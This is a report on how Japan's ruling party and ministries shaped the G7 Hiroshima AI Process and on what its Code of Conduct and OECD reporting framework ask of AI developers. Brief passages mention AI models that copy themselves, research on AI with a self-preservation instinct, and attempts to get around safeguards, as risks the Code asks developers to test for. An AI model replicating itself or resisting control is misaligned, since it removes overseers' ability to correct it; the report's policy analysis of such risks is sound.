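# Japan's LDP AI Project Team and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

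## The project team and what its 2023 white paper asked for

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's joint work on how to govern the most advanced AI systems. G7 leaders launched it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and before the end of that year it had produced two texts for organizations that build such systems: a short list of Guiding Principles and a longer, voluntary Code of Conduct. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. Three and a half months before the summit, its ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had set up a small committee on AI. In April the committee completed a white paper that urged the government, among many other things, to use the summit to help shape international rules. The party has since claimed some credit for the Process. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) lists Japan's leadership of the Process among the steps that took AI policy "from proposals to implementation". Whether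 that claim is justified depends first on what the party proposed.

The G7, or Group of Seven, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. Its leaders' statements are political promises that no parliament ratifies, so a government that ignores one embarrasses itself in front of its peers but breaks no law. The presidency passes to a different member each year. The country that holds it hosts the summit and the ministers' meetings, picks the priorities and leads the drafting. It has considerable influence over what the group discusses but much less over what it concludes, because every other member has to agree to the text.

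### How an LDP paper reaches the cabinet

An LDP project team is a group of the party's members of parliament who write proposals on one subject. The Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs started on 3 February 2023 inside the party's Digital Society Promotion Headquarters. The headquarters is part of the Policy Research Council, where the LDP decides its policies.

The council has unusual leverage because LDP-led governments have long taken their bills to the party before parliament. A bill passes through the council's specialist divisions, then its board, then a separate General Council, after which LDP members must vote for it. Ministries therefore have good reason to know what the party's policy organs want. A white paper goes the other way, from the party to the government. According to an encyclopedia article on the *Policy Research Council of the Liberal Democratic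 Party*, the council usually passes its policies to the cabinet, and the budget proposal reflects them.

The AI paper took this route. The blogger nishio's *AI web3 White Paper* reproduces a post in which the team's chair announced that the council had approved the paper, which made it party policy. It also reproduces a party news item saying that the team delivered the paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May, ten days before the summit opened. Such handovers are routine. *Handing Over of a Proposal from the Liberal Democratic Party's Headquarters* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records one to Prime Minister Takaichi on economic growth. The digital headquarters also gives the digital minister a proposal each year, most recently in May 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026"* (2026).

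No law obliges a prime minister to act on the proposals he receives. The channel works because the same party makes and receives them, often through the same people. The AI team's chair had become digital minister by 2025 and received that year's proposal, as the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025) shows. Outside experts made the move sooner. The government's new AI Strategy Council held its first meeting two days after the handover to Kishida, and the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list eight experts, three of whom had advised the team.

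### The team and its advisers

Masaaki Taira, a lower house member, chaired the project team and also ran the party's team on web3, a loose term for internet services built on blockchains. Akihisa Shiozaki was secretary general of both teams. According to his WebX conference biography, *Akihisa Shiozaki*, he had been a corporate crisis lawyer whose clients faced product recalls and interest-rate manipulation inquiries, and had worked as a policy adviser in the prime minister's office in 2006 and 2007.

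The team held seven hearings in seven weeks, all listed in an annex to the Japanese draft of the paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), dated 30 March. The first, on 3 February, covered AI policy at home and abroad, with officials from the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency and a lawyer, Hiroyuki Sanbe. Two weeks later, the professors Yutaka Matsuo and Kazuto Ataka spoke on national strategy. The third hearing covered regulation, with the Digital Agency and a trade association for companies that sell AI contract review. In March the team heard from Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology, a co-founder of the AI security firm Robust Intelligence, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony's computer science laboratory, the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, Microsoft's Japanese arm on ChatGPT and OpenAI, a University of Tokyo professor on personal AI, and finally the chief operating officer of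 Stability AI, which makes image generators. No consumer or civil-rights group appears on the list, although human rights violations are the first of the paper's three categories of risk.

A working group of outsiders helped sort the issues and write the text. The draft names four lawyers, including Sanbe and Jun Okada, and a McKinsey consultant who is not named in the final English edition. Sanbe's law firm announced in *AI White Paper* (2023) that the draft included his working group's recommendations.

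His influence on the regulatory chapter is easy to see. On 24 February, midway through the hearings, he gave a talk to a business federation, and his slides are available as Sanbe (三部), *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* (2023). He listed the inflow of AI products with espionage functions into the home market among the dangers. That phrase and his remark that hard law alone cannot cover AI without gaps both appear almost unaltered in the white paper.

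### The argument on regulation

Hiroki Habuka defines soft law as guidance or standards with no legally binding power in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Hard law means statutes backed by penalties. Japan opted for soft law in 2019, when the government published its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven broad aims ranging from privacy to innovation, and left companies to work towards them with the help of guidelines. In 2021 the economy ministry judged binding rules for AI across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment", Habuka reports in an earlier CSIS paper, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*. The ministry thought that detailed rules would lag behind the technology and stifle it. Laws on particular fields, such as medicine and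 transport, still applied to AI.

The team began its case for a rethink by describing what other governments were doing. The EU had been drafting a law that sorted AI uses into four levels of risk. Sanbe told his business audience that it would ban the worst uses, put heavy obligations on the high-risk ones, and apply to Japanese companies that did AI business with the EU, with fines of up to 30 million euros or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. In the United States, the team wrote, members of both parties had been working on bills since about 2019, and the US and the EU had begun to aim for compatible legal systems. China already had binding rules in force.

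Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, had spread faster than anyone had planned for and upset the premises of the 2019 policy. The team gave three reasons why Japan could no longer treat its rules as a domestic matter: AI products would increasingly cross borders, the leading foundation models ran mainly on European and American platforms, and security risks, including military use, were growing. It therefore concluded that the risks of deliberately choosing a framework wholly different from the Western one would come to outweigh the benefits. It also warned that a wide gap with the international debate would probably isolate Japan's AI market.

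Sanbe had put the same point to his audience as a choice between joining the main democracies, which were all moving in one direction, and Japan going its own way. He also disputed the objection that rules kill innovation. He argued that if a self-driving car hits a cyclist and nobody can tell who is liable, the public will reject the cars and the industry will disappear. His other example was a Japanese company that sold facial recognition to the British police. A court then ruled that the police's use of it was unlawful. He thought the company would have known to sell elsewhere if the EU's rules had existed earlier.

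The argument is weakest on the United States. Habuka, writing at about the same time, divided the G7 differently. He put France, Germany, Italy and Canada in the hard-law camp and Japan, Britain and the United States in the soft-law camp, though he thought the United States might move if Congress passed a bill such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Sanbe thought the United States was already moving toward hard law. His slides describe a federal privacy bill as likely to pass with support from both parties. American law firms also reported a recent turn to hard law in a survey he was commissioned to carry out, which Japan's communications ministry (総務省) published in *EUのAI規則案や米国におけるAIに関する法・倫理についての欧米における意見*. The team adopted Sanbe's view. Congress did not pass the privacy bill, and by the end of 2024 the United States had still enacted no AI legislation, as CSIS's *New Government Policy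 Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* points out. This undercuts the argument because if Europe and America disagree, there is no single Western framework for Japan to match, and any choice it makes will set it apart from one of them.

The second reason, about foreign models, could also support the opposite policy. If the companies that make the models must obey European law anyway, Japan might get much of the protection without passing a statute. The team did not consider that possibility.

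Still, the conclusion was modest. The team warned against a *wholly* different framework, which leaves plenty of room for a partly different one. A few pages later, it said that hard law alone could not keep up with AI and that the government should combine it with guidelines and standards.

### The risks the team had in mind

The paper sorts the dangers that foreign lawmakers were discussing into three groups. Under human rights, health and safety, it lists crime, the exploitation of children and disabled people, authoritarian-style state surveillance, and breaches of privacy. National security covers military use, cyberattacks, leaks of data and technology abroad, disinformation, and the espionage products Sanbe had warned of. The third group, interference in democracy, covers foreign meddling in elections, false claims about history or culture that inflame public opinion, deepfakes of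 politicians, and large numbers of machine-written comments on draft laws.

Nearly all of these are things that people do with AI. None concerns a system that behaves in ways its developer did not intend, or a developer who cannot tell what a new model can do. The team mentioned errors, bias and "plausible lies" in its opening chapter but did not include them in the three groups.

The first of two recommendations is that the government study how the EU, the United States, China and others were regulating AI, and consider concretely which areas might need countermeasures in Japan, including legislation. The three groups are given as examples of such areas. The recommendation does not specify a bill, regulator or deadline.

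### What the G7 recommendation says

The second recommendation links the paper to Hiroshima. The English summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *The AI White Paper* (2023), recommends that Japan "actively and strategically engage in discussions on international rules" on the use of AI in various international forums, "including the G7 Summit, which Japan chairs this year".

The team thus treated the summit as one occasion among several, where the government should take part in a discussion. It did not propose a new G7 process or a code of conduct. Its recommendation concerned the *use* of AI and did not single out the developers of the most capable models for separate rules. The idea of raising AI at the G7 was not new. Habuka already expected the digital ministers to discuss it that year, and thought the host's approach might have "considerable influence" on any consensus. The recommendation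 added the ruling party's backing, and with the two adverbs the team told the government to arrive with a plan of its own.

The English summary goes further than the Japanese. It ends by asking Japan to cooperate with other countries "to establish global frameworks for AI utilization", while the Japanese sentence asks only that Japan join the debate on rule-making in coordination with other countries.

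The recommendation is also one of only two, out of thirty in the Japanese version, that deal with rules for AI's gravest risks or with international rules. The other is the study of foreign laws. Ten concern Japan's capacity to develop AI: shared computing power, chip design, Japanese training data and skilled people. Six are about AI in government, where the team wanted quick pilot projects such as drafting ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. Five concern private companies. Even in the chapter on regulation, more recommendations deal with speeding up deregulation, copyright guidelines and schools than with AI's dangers.

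Throughout the paper, the team worries about Japan falling behind. Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries in a digital competitiveness table, and Japanese authors accounted for 1.5% of the papers at a leading computer-vision conference, against 45% for Chinese ones. The team also notes in the draft that the performance of foundation models improves sharply once training uses somewhere between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations. It used this figure to argue for public investment in computers, though a regulator could have used it to decide which models need special scrutiny.

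The recommendations changed little between the draft of 30 March and the final version, judging by the latter's summary, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), whose file dates from 13 April. The draft's cover is stamped "strictly confidential", though Sanbe's firm announced its publication on 30 March. In the summary, a problem of "language bias" in training data became one of "data bias", and "undue interference" in democracy became "interference". The G7 recommendation is identical in both Japanese texts. The full English edition says that the risks of a separate framework will outweigh the benefits "in the near future", where the Japanese draft has *izure*, "sooner or later", but this difference may come from the translation.

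## How the proposals reached the G7 presidency

The project team had written its G7 recommendation by 30 March 2023, and the G7 leaders announced the Hiroshima AI Process on 20 May. In the seven weeks between, the head of OpenAI visited Tokyo, the G7's digital ministers agreed to hold talks on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), and the team delivered its paper to the prime minister. The ministers agreed to the talks before the team delivered the paper, which matters for the party's claim.

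### Altman in Tokyo, ministers in Takasaki

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, met Kishida on 10 April. According to the Taipei Times, he told reporters that they had discussed the technology's potential and how to limit its downsides, and that OpenAI was looking at opening an office in Japan. He also spoke to the project team that day. An annex to the team's next white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), lists his talk, on the use of ChatGPT and other AI, as the first of 33 meetings over the following year.

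The team's idea about the G7 was already in the LDP's draft eleven days earlier, so it cannot have come from Altman. He may have made Kishida more interested in the subject, but none of his reported remarks were about the G7 or international rules.

The G7's digital and technology ministers met on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists Taro Kono, Japan's digital minister, and Takeaki Matsumoto, its communications minister, among the chairs. Talk of ChatGPT dominated the meeting. Asia News Network (2023) reported that every minister spoke about AI and that one participant called the discussions "very intense".

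Some members had their own urgent reasons to discuss generative AI. Italy had taken ChatGPT offline in March to investigate a possible breach of data rules and had lifted the ban only the day before the meeting began. EU lawmakers had just reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of their AI law, which included copyright measures for generative AI. The Jakarta Post's *G7 should adopt risk-based AI regulation, ministers say* (2023) reports both events and quotes the ministers' plan to "convene future G7 discussions on generative AI". The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) adds that they wanted these talks "as soon as possible". According to the news site 客観日本 (2023), they intended to meet again later in the year and aim for guidelines.

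By the end of April, all the G7 governments had agreed to discuss generative AI together, but Kishida had not yet formally received the white paper. The handover therefore came too late to explain what the ministers agreed. Earlier influence is still possible, since the paper had been in circulation for a month and officials from Kono's Digital Agency had spoken at two of the team's hearings.

### From the handover to the summit

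The team gave Kishida its AI paper on 9 May, along with its sister team's web3 paper. The only source for the date is nishio's machine-translated copy of the party's news item.

Kishida also announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May, at a meeting with six people in their thirties and forties, several of whom ran AI businesses. Jiji Press (2023) reported in *AI戦略会議を新設* that one guest, Fumiko Kudo, who worked for a body linked to the World Economic Forum, asked him for international rules on the practical use of AI. Kishida therefore received much the same advice from two sources that day.

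The council first met on the morning of 11 May, for forty minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. Officials could hardly have recruited eight experts and gathered ministers or their deputies from across the government in the two days after the 9 May handover, so they must have planned the council beforehand. The handover was therefore mostly ceremonial, and if the team's paper prompted the council, it did so earlier, through the published text or through people who knew both sides.

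The summit opened on 19 May. The leaders discussed AI, the world economy and trade at a working lunch of about 80 minutes. They agreed that ministers should promptly discuss generative AI as the "Hiroshima AI Process" and report the results within the year. The Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) reproduces a summary of the lunch along with the digital passages of the leaders' communiqué, the joint statement they issued the next day.

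In the communiqué, the leaders observed that the international governance of new digital technologies had "not necessarily kept pace" with the technologies themselves. They wanted to "immediately take stock" of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI, and they told ministers to "establish the Hiroshima AI process" through a G7 working group. The ministers were to do this in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly rich democracies that had adopted AI principles in 2019, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a multi-stakeholder body that runs practical AI projects.

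The sources differ on what was due by the end of 2023. The English sentence ends "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", and the deadline could apply to setting up the Process or to holding the discussions. In the government's provisional Japanese translation, ministers are to *establish* the Process within the year. The summary of the lunch sets the strictest deadline, with results due by the end of 2023, and the G7 met it.

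The leaders suggested five topics: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and foreign manipulation of information, and the responsible use of the technology. The ministers had listed the same five in the same order in Takasaki. The communications ministry (総務省) set the two lists side by side in its December 2023 slides, *広島ＡＩプロセスについて*. The ministers had also planned to draw on the OECD and GPAI. The leaders added a name, a working group, a date and their own authority. 客観日本 likewise concluded that the leaders had built on the Takasaki statement and on work the OECD had already started.

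The communiqué contains no plan for a code of conduct and no separate rules for the companies that build the most capable models. The leaders accepted that approaches "may vary across G7 members" and stressed interoperability, meaning that countries' rules should work together without being identical. This suited Japan. The project team had warned against a framework wholly unlike the West's, and the wording let Japan stay close to its partners without copying the EU's law. But it would also have suited any government that preferred guidelines to statutes, so it is weak evidence of the team's influence.

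### Who briefed whom

The annex to the 2024 white paper lists the date, subject and speakers of each meeting. The team met nineteen times from April to December 2023, and five of those meetings had an item on the G7. At those five, ministries reported to the team on events that had already happened.

| Step in the G7 or the government | Briefing to the team | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital ministers' declaration, 30 April | 11 May | Communications ministry |
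| Hiroshima summit, 19–21 May | 25 May | Communications, foreign and economy ministries, Digital Agency |
| Ministries discuss Japan's stance on the Process, 12 July | 18 July | Communications ministry |
| Leaders publish the Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct, 30 October | 8 November | Communications ministry |
| Ministers agree the full package, 1 December; leaders endorse it, 6 December | 7 December | Communications ministry |

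The team was well informed, often within days. Four ministries and agencies briefed it on the summit, which is a lot of attention for a party committee but fits the LDP's role in approving government policy. Members of parliament can also object and make requests at a briefing, but the annex does not record what anyone said.

The team had no listed session on the Process between 18 July and 8 November, when the G7 did most of its drafting. On 7 September, when the G7 ministers met online to discuss the Process, the team was hearing from Meta, NEC and the Japanese AI company ABEJA about language models. Later that month it had a session on AI regulation in other countries, and in October Google described its work on responsible AI. These subjects overlap with what the G7 was discussing, and members may well have talked to officials privately, but there is no sign in the list that the team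 worked on the G7 texts as a group.

The government prepared its position elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's *第3回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that on 26 June the AI Strategy Council discussed how Japan should handle the Process, and that the council's unpublished papers included a questionnaire and draft answers. On 12 July the AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from across the ministries, heard a report on the second meeting of the G7 working group and exchanged views on Japan's stance. The Cabinet Office's *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) gives the agenda but none of the arguments. The communications ministry briefed the project team on 18 July.

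The AI Strategic Council was another possible route for the team's ideas, because three of its members had advised the team: Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired the council, Hiroaki Kitano and Jun Okada. All three attended on 26 June. The council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, which its members compiled after the summit, had already advised that Japan "should lead the discussion" on international rules through the Process. This went further than the white paper's advice to engage in such discussions. But all three men had established careers in AI or technology law and could have formed their opinions without the LDP. Their presence shows that the two groups shared advisers, but not in which direction ideas passed between them.

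The entry for 7 December might record something the team sent rather than received. The Japanese text consists of a few nouns: an LDP proposal or request, the Hiroshima AI Process, and a summary of the digital ministers' meeting, all under the name of the communications ministry. The English edition renders this as a proposal that the LDP submitted to the Process. The Japanese is too terse to show who submitted what to whom, and no LDP proposal of that date has been found. The nearest is the LDP's emergency proposal on AI safety of 14 December, which is addressed to the Japanese government and mainly concerns domestic policy. The leaders had already endorsed the year's results on 6 December, so a proposal submitted the next day could have affected only later work.

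### Rival accounts of where the Process came from

The party first made its claim in the emergency proposal of 14 December and made a stronger version in April 2024. The December proposal said that the white paper "and other things" had prompted faster work on AI policy in the government, and that various efforts had then begun, including Kishida's call for the Process and the AI Strategy Council. The team's 2024 white paper dropped the qualification "and other things" and described the team's first paper as "the beginning of everything" and the Big Bang of Japanese AI. It also said that the government had carried out most of the team's proposals, citing Kishida's launch of the Process as an example.

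The December version is easier to defend because the white paper came before the Takasaki meeting, the council and the summit, and had the governing party's approval. The April version is harder to accept because the team had asked only that the government take an active part in discussions, which a government hosting the G7 months after the release of ChatGPT would probably have done anyway.

Seiji Kihara, then deputy chief cabinet secretary and one of Kishida's closest aides, gave a different account a fortnight after the summit and did not mention the white paper. In a newsletter for his supporters, 木原誠二後援会's *Ｇ７広島サミットを終えて* (2023), he described sitting in on the meeting with Altman. He wrote that Kishida had wanted to hear directly from a developer and had been the first G7 leader to do so. He added that Japan had used its presidency to create the Process because AI crosses borders, which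 makes international rules important.

Kihara was present and wrote soon after the events, which gives his account some weight, but it is a politician's newsletter meant to show his prime minister in a good light. He did not mention the party, but this proves little because he also left out the Takasaki meeting, from which the leaders took their list of topics. He described Altman's visit and the launch of the Process together and linked them through the cross-border nature of AI, but he did not write that Altman had suggested the Process.

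The communications ministry's work on AI guidelines goes back further, to 2016, when Japan had last hosted the G7. Its minister proposed guidelines for AI research and development at that year's meeting of G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu. According to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), the ministry then convened a council of experts, which published draft guidelines "for international discussions" in July 2017 and guidelines on the use of AI in August 2019. The OECD and the G20, a wider group of large economies, both adopted AI principles in 2019, the G20 under Japanese chairmanship.

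Officials and politicians have often begun their accounts of the Process with the 2016 meeting. Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry, who chaired the G7 working group, did so in a talk whose slides are published as *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024). Sanae Takaichi, who was the minister in 2016, wrote as prime minister in March 2026 to the Friends Group, the countries and regions that support the Process. She traced Japan's leadership to her own proposal ten years earlier and, although she is an LDP politician, did not mention the party's project team either.

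Japan was ready because of the 2016 precedent. The ministry had experienced negotiators, contacts at the OECD and a habit of using the presidency to raise AI. ChatGPT, rather than the precedent, explains why the G7 turned to generative AI in the spring of 2023.

The G7's documents support the ministries' version. In their September statement (G7, 2023), the digital ministers described their work as "building on" their discussions in April. The communications ministry's slides trace the same path from Takasaki to Hiroshima and on to December without mentioning the party. In an article, the Government of Japan credits the leaders' direction at the summit. Official histories seldom mention party committees, but here the shared list of topics independently confirms the link to the party's proposals.

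In March 2023 the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives also published recommendations for the G7 summit. *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* recommended common standards for assessing and managing risk, support for forums where governments, companies and civil society could coordinate quickly, and respect for differences between countries. An addendum covered generative AI. Arisa Ema, who worked at the institute, joined the AI Strategy Council in May.

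The proposal that most resembles what the leaders did came from Sakamura, a computer scientist. In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, which he wrote before the summit, he argued that a country that regulates generative AI alone puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, so countries need to make the rules together. He wanted each G7 member to bring a draft to Hiroshima and the group to agree on "initiating the rule-making process". He also suggested standard rules for the human feedback that developers use to train their models, and limits on research into AI with an instinct for self-preservation, but the communiqué includes neither.

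Sakamura's text is closer to the Hiroshima AI Process than the white paper is, but nobody has shown that he caused the Process. Several people in Japan had the same idea within the same few months, so the similarity between the LDP's recommendation and the outcome does not show who was responsible. The G7 would very probably have discussed generative AI in 2023 without the white paper, since its ministers had already agreed to do so.

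In the three weeks between the Takasaki meeting and the summit, a plan for ministers' talks became a leaders' project, named after the city that Kishida represents in parliament. The party's backing could have made a difference at this stage by assuring him that the LDP would support an ambitious initiative. The party itself credits Kishida with proposing the Process, and no published account explains in detail what persuaded him.

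## What the Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct ask, and how they are applied

Between the Hiroshima summit and the end of 2023, the G7 turned its leaders' five broad topics into a list of actions for organizations that build advanced AI. It published the list in stages, and the changes between versions show how much the governments were willing to ask of companies.

### Drafting the texts

In July and August, the OECD compiled a preparatory report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, based on what G7 members told it. On 7 September, the G7's digital ministers met online, welcomed the report and committed themselves to a code of conduct for developers, which they called "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They also published ten draft principles.

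The outline began as a Japanese proposal. Hideki Murai, the prime minister's adviser who led the government's AI Strategy Team, told the AI Strategy Council this the next day and added that the council had discussed the proposal at its previous meeting (Cabinet Office of Japan, *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). This is better evidence of Japanese influence than the launch of the Process, because it concerns the content of the texts. But it points to the ministries and the council rather than the LDP project team, whose white paper had no list of duties for developers.

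The leaders welcomed the finished Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on 30 October. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the Code and told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year. The ten principles had become eleven, with a new one on training data, personal data and intellectual property. The first principle, which in September covered only the period before release, now covered a system's whole life. Officials had added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information. They had also softened the principle on watermarks, which now applied only "where technically feasible".

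On 1 December the ministers agreed the Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combines the OECD's report, the Guiding Principles, the Code and a set of joint projects, such as work with UNESCO on disinformation. The main change was to extend the principles to "all AI actors", including companies that deploy or provide advanced AI and the people who use it. Each is to apply the principles as far as they fit its role. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic system can watch for faults and report them, but it has no say in how the developer tests the model. The Code still applies only to developers.

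The ministers also added a twelfth principle, under which everyone should improve their own and others' digital literacy, including on how AI can spread disinformation. The Cabinet Office's *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that a member of Japan's AI Strategy Council had complained on 7 November that the principles did not mention disinformation. The complaint was fair, since disinformation was one of the leaders' five topics and only the Code mentioned it. The minutes do not show whether the complaint led to the new principle.

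### Law, voluntary promises and monitoring

The G7 never settled whether laws should back the Code. In September the ministers accepted that members might use legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination, and the final texts let each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. Governments that favoured binding rules and those that favoured non-binding ones could therefore both agree to the Code. *The Illusion of International Consensus*, by the lawyers Schildkraut and Millar (2024), examines the different approaches behind the shared code, and its title describes the result fairly. The published statements do not show which governments wanted stricter terms or which resisted them.

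The G7 also left monitoring for later. In the Code, it committed to "develop proposals" for monitoring tools, but said it "may explore" effective monitoring mechanisms. In December the ministers put the proposals on their work plan for 2024.

At the September meeting of Japan's council, a member asked who would check that developers kept to a code of conduct, and pointed out that the Council of Europe, which was drafting an AI treaty, was discussing independent supervisory bodies. In November, a member urged caution about certification, saying that companies with Japan's privacy certificate had still had data incidents and that an audit of an AI system soon goes out of date if the system keeps learning. A certificate could therefore mislead the public into thinking that someone had vouched for the whole model.

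### The eleven actions

The Guiding Principles and the Code share the same eleven headings. The Code gives more detail under each, but is weaker on transparency about training datasets. Under the principles, archived online in AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), developers should support appropriate transparency about these datasets, while the Code includes it only as one of several measures that "could" be appropriate.

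Both texts cover "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The G7 set no threshold of computing power or performance, so organizations decide for themselves whether their systems are covered.

The first two actions concern testing and reducing risk. Developers should test their systems at several points before and after release, in secure environments, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. Developers should keep records of their data and decisions so that others can trace what went wrong. After release, they should watch for faults and misuse, and the G7 encourages them to reward outsiders who report weaknesses.

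Under the first action, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* names seven dangers that developers should consider "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including help that makes them easier for non-state groups to obtain
- offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- harm to health or safety, including through a system's use of tools or its control of machines and critical infrastructure
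- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions, in which one event badly affects a whole city, field of activity or community

Unlike the LDP's white paper, the list includes models that copy themselves, and the G7 told developers to look for accidental risks as well as intentional ones. Much of the list closely matches the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from American AI companies in July 2023. This part draws little from the LDP's paper, whatever Japan contributed to the outline.

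The third action asks developers to publish a report on every significant new release, with details of its safety evaluations, red-teaming results, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. The fourth asks them to share information with one another, governments and researchers about dangerous capabilities, incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, while protecting intellectual property. The fifth asks them to write and publish policies for managing risk, and to train their staff to follow them.

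The sixth action, on security, is unusually specific. Developers should limit access to model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. They should also have a programme for detecting insider threats. Under the seventh, they should mark AI-made content, for instance with a watermark, and try to build tools that let users check whether content came from the developer's system. The mark should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.

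Developers should prioritise investment in research on safety and other risks (action 8) and in AI for problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9). Under action 10, they should help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them. Action 11 asks for good-quality training data and protection of personal data and intellectual property. The wording is softest here, as the G7 "encourages" safeguards for copyright-protected content, although it adds that developers should obey the applicable law.

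### An example: releasing a new model

Suppose a company is about to finish a model that writes software and can operate other programs. The Code would apply roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the company should do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Record data and main decisions (action 1), restrict access to the weights (6), check data quality and protect personal data (11) | Which records to keep and how much to disclose about its data |
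| Before release | Test for the seven dangers, with outsiders taking part, and reduce the risks it finds (1) | Which dangers are relevant, who tests, and how much remaining risk is reasonable |
| Release | Publish a report on the model (3) and its risk policies (5), and mark the model's output (7) | How much detail to give and whether marking is technically feasible |
| After release | Look for faults and misuse (2), and share information about incidents (4) | Which incidents to share, with whom and how soon |

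Actions 8, 9 and 10 apply to the company's work as a whole rather than to one release.

If the testers find that the model can discover and exploit flaws in widely used software, the company should reduce the risk, but the G7 did not set a level of danger at which it must stop. The Code says systems should not pose "unreasonable risks" but does not define the term. The G7 noted that hacking capabilities can help defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The company could cancel the release, offer the model only to security teams, or release it widely with filters and monitoring. It could defend any of these choices under the Code and would not need anyone's approval to make them.

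### The reporting framework

Italy inherited the G7's promise of monitoring when it took over the presidency in 2024. Ministers returned to the subject in the Trento Declaration of 15 March, and the G7 called on the OECD to develop a monitoring mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organizations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*.

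The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that had committed to take part. Six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and seven were Japanese.

The framework is a public questionnaire. Most questions in the first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, were open, such as how an organization defines different types of risk or when it tests systems in secure environments. An organization declares that its answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full and expects an update every year. OECD staff check that the organization is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true.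 The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

A developer that ignores or breaks the Code therefore faces no fine and risks little more than embarrassment. The OECD's one sanction is that it may remove an organization from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. But because the OECD does not examine the substance of the reports, someone else would normally have to discover the breach.

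The G7's answer is in the Code, which asks developers to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. On this view, penalties are a matter for national law. Some governments have since acted. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that by August 2026, developers of the most powerful models had to report serious incidents to the authorities in the EU and California. The G7's answer is much weaker in countries without such a law, where the Code may be the only text asking developers to test for these dangers.

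### What the first reports showed

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and analysed 20 later that year. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now gives the first-round total as 25. The most detailed outside review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), covers the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Japanese organizations wrote nine of them and American ones seven. Canadian and German organizations submitted two per country, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark had one apiece. None came from Britain, France or Italy, the other three G7 members.

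In their reports, developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Most organizations told users when AI was involved, but only larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar tools. Several participants found that writing the report helped them internally because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what.

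The reports made it hard to compare companies. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on models. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it did not deploy advanced AI systems. Some foundation model developers, which had the most to report, mainly pointed to documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice.

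The answers were also hard to check. Bogen and colleagues found that organizations described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and that most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. The reviewers blamed both the companies and the questions, many of which asked only whether an organization did something.

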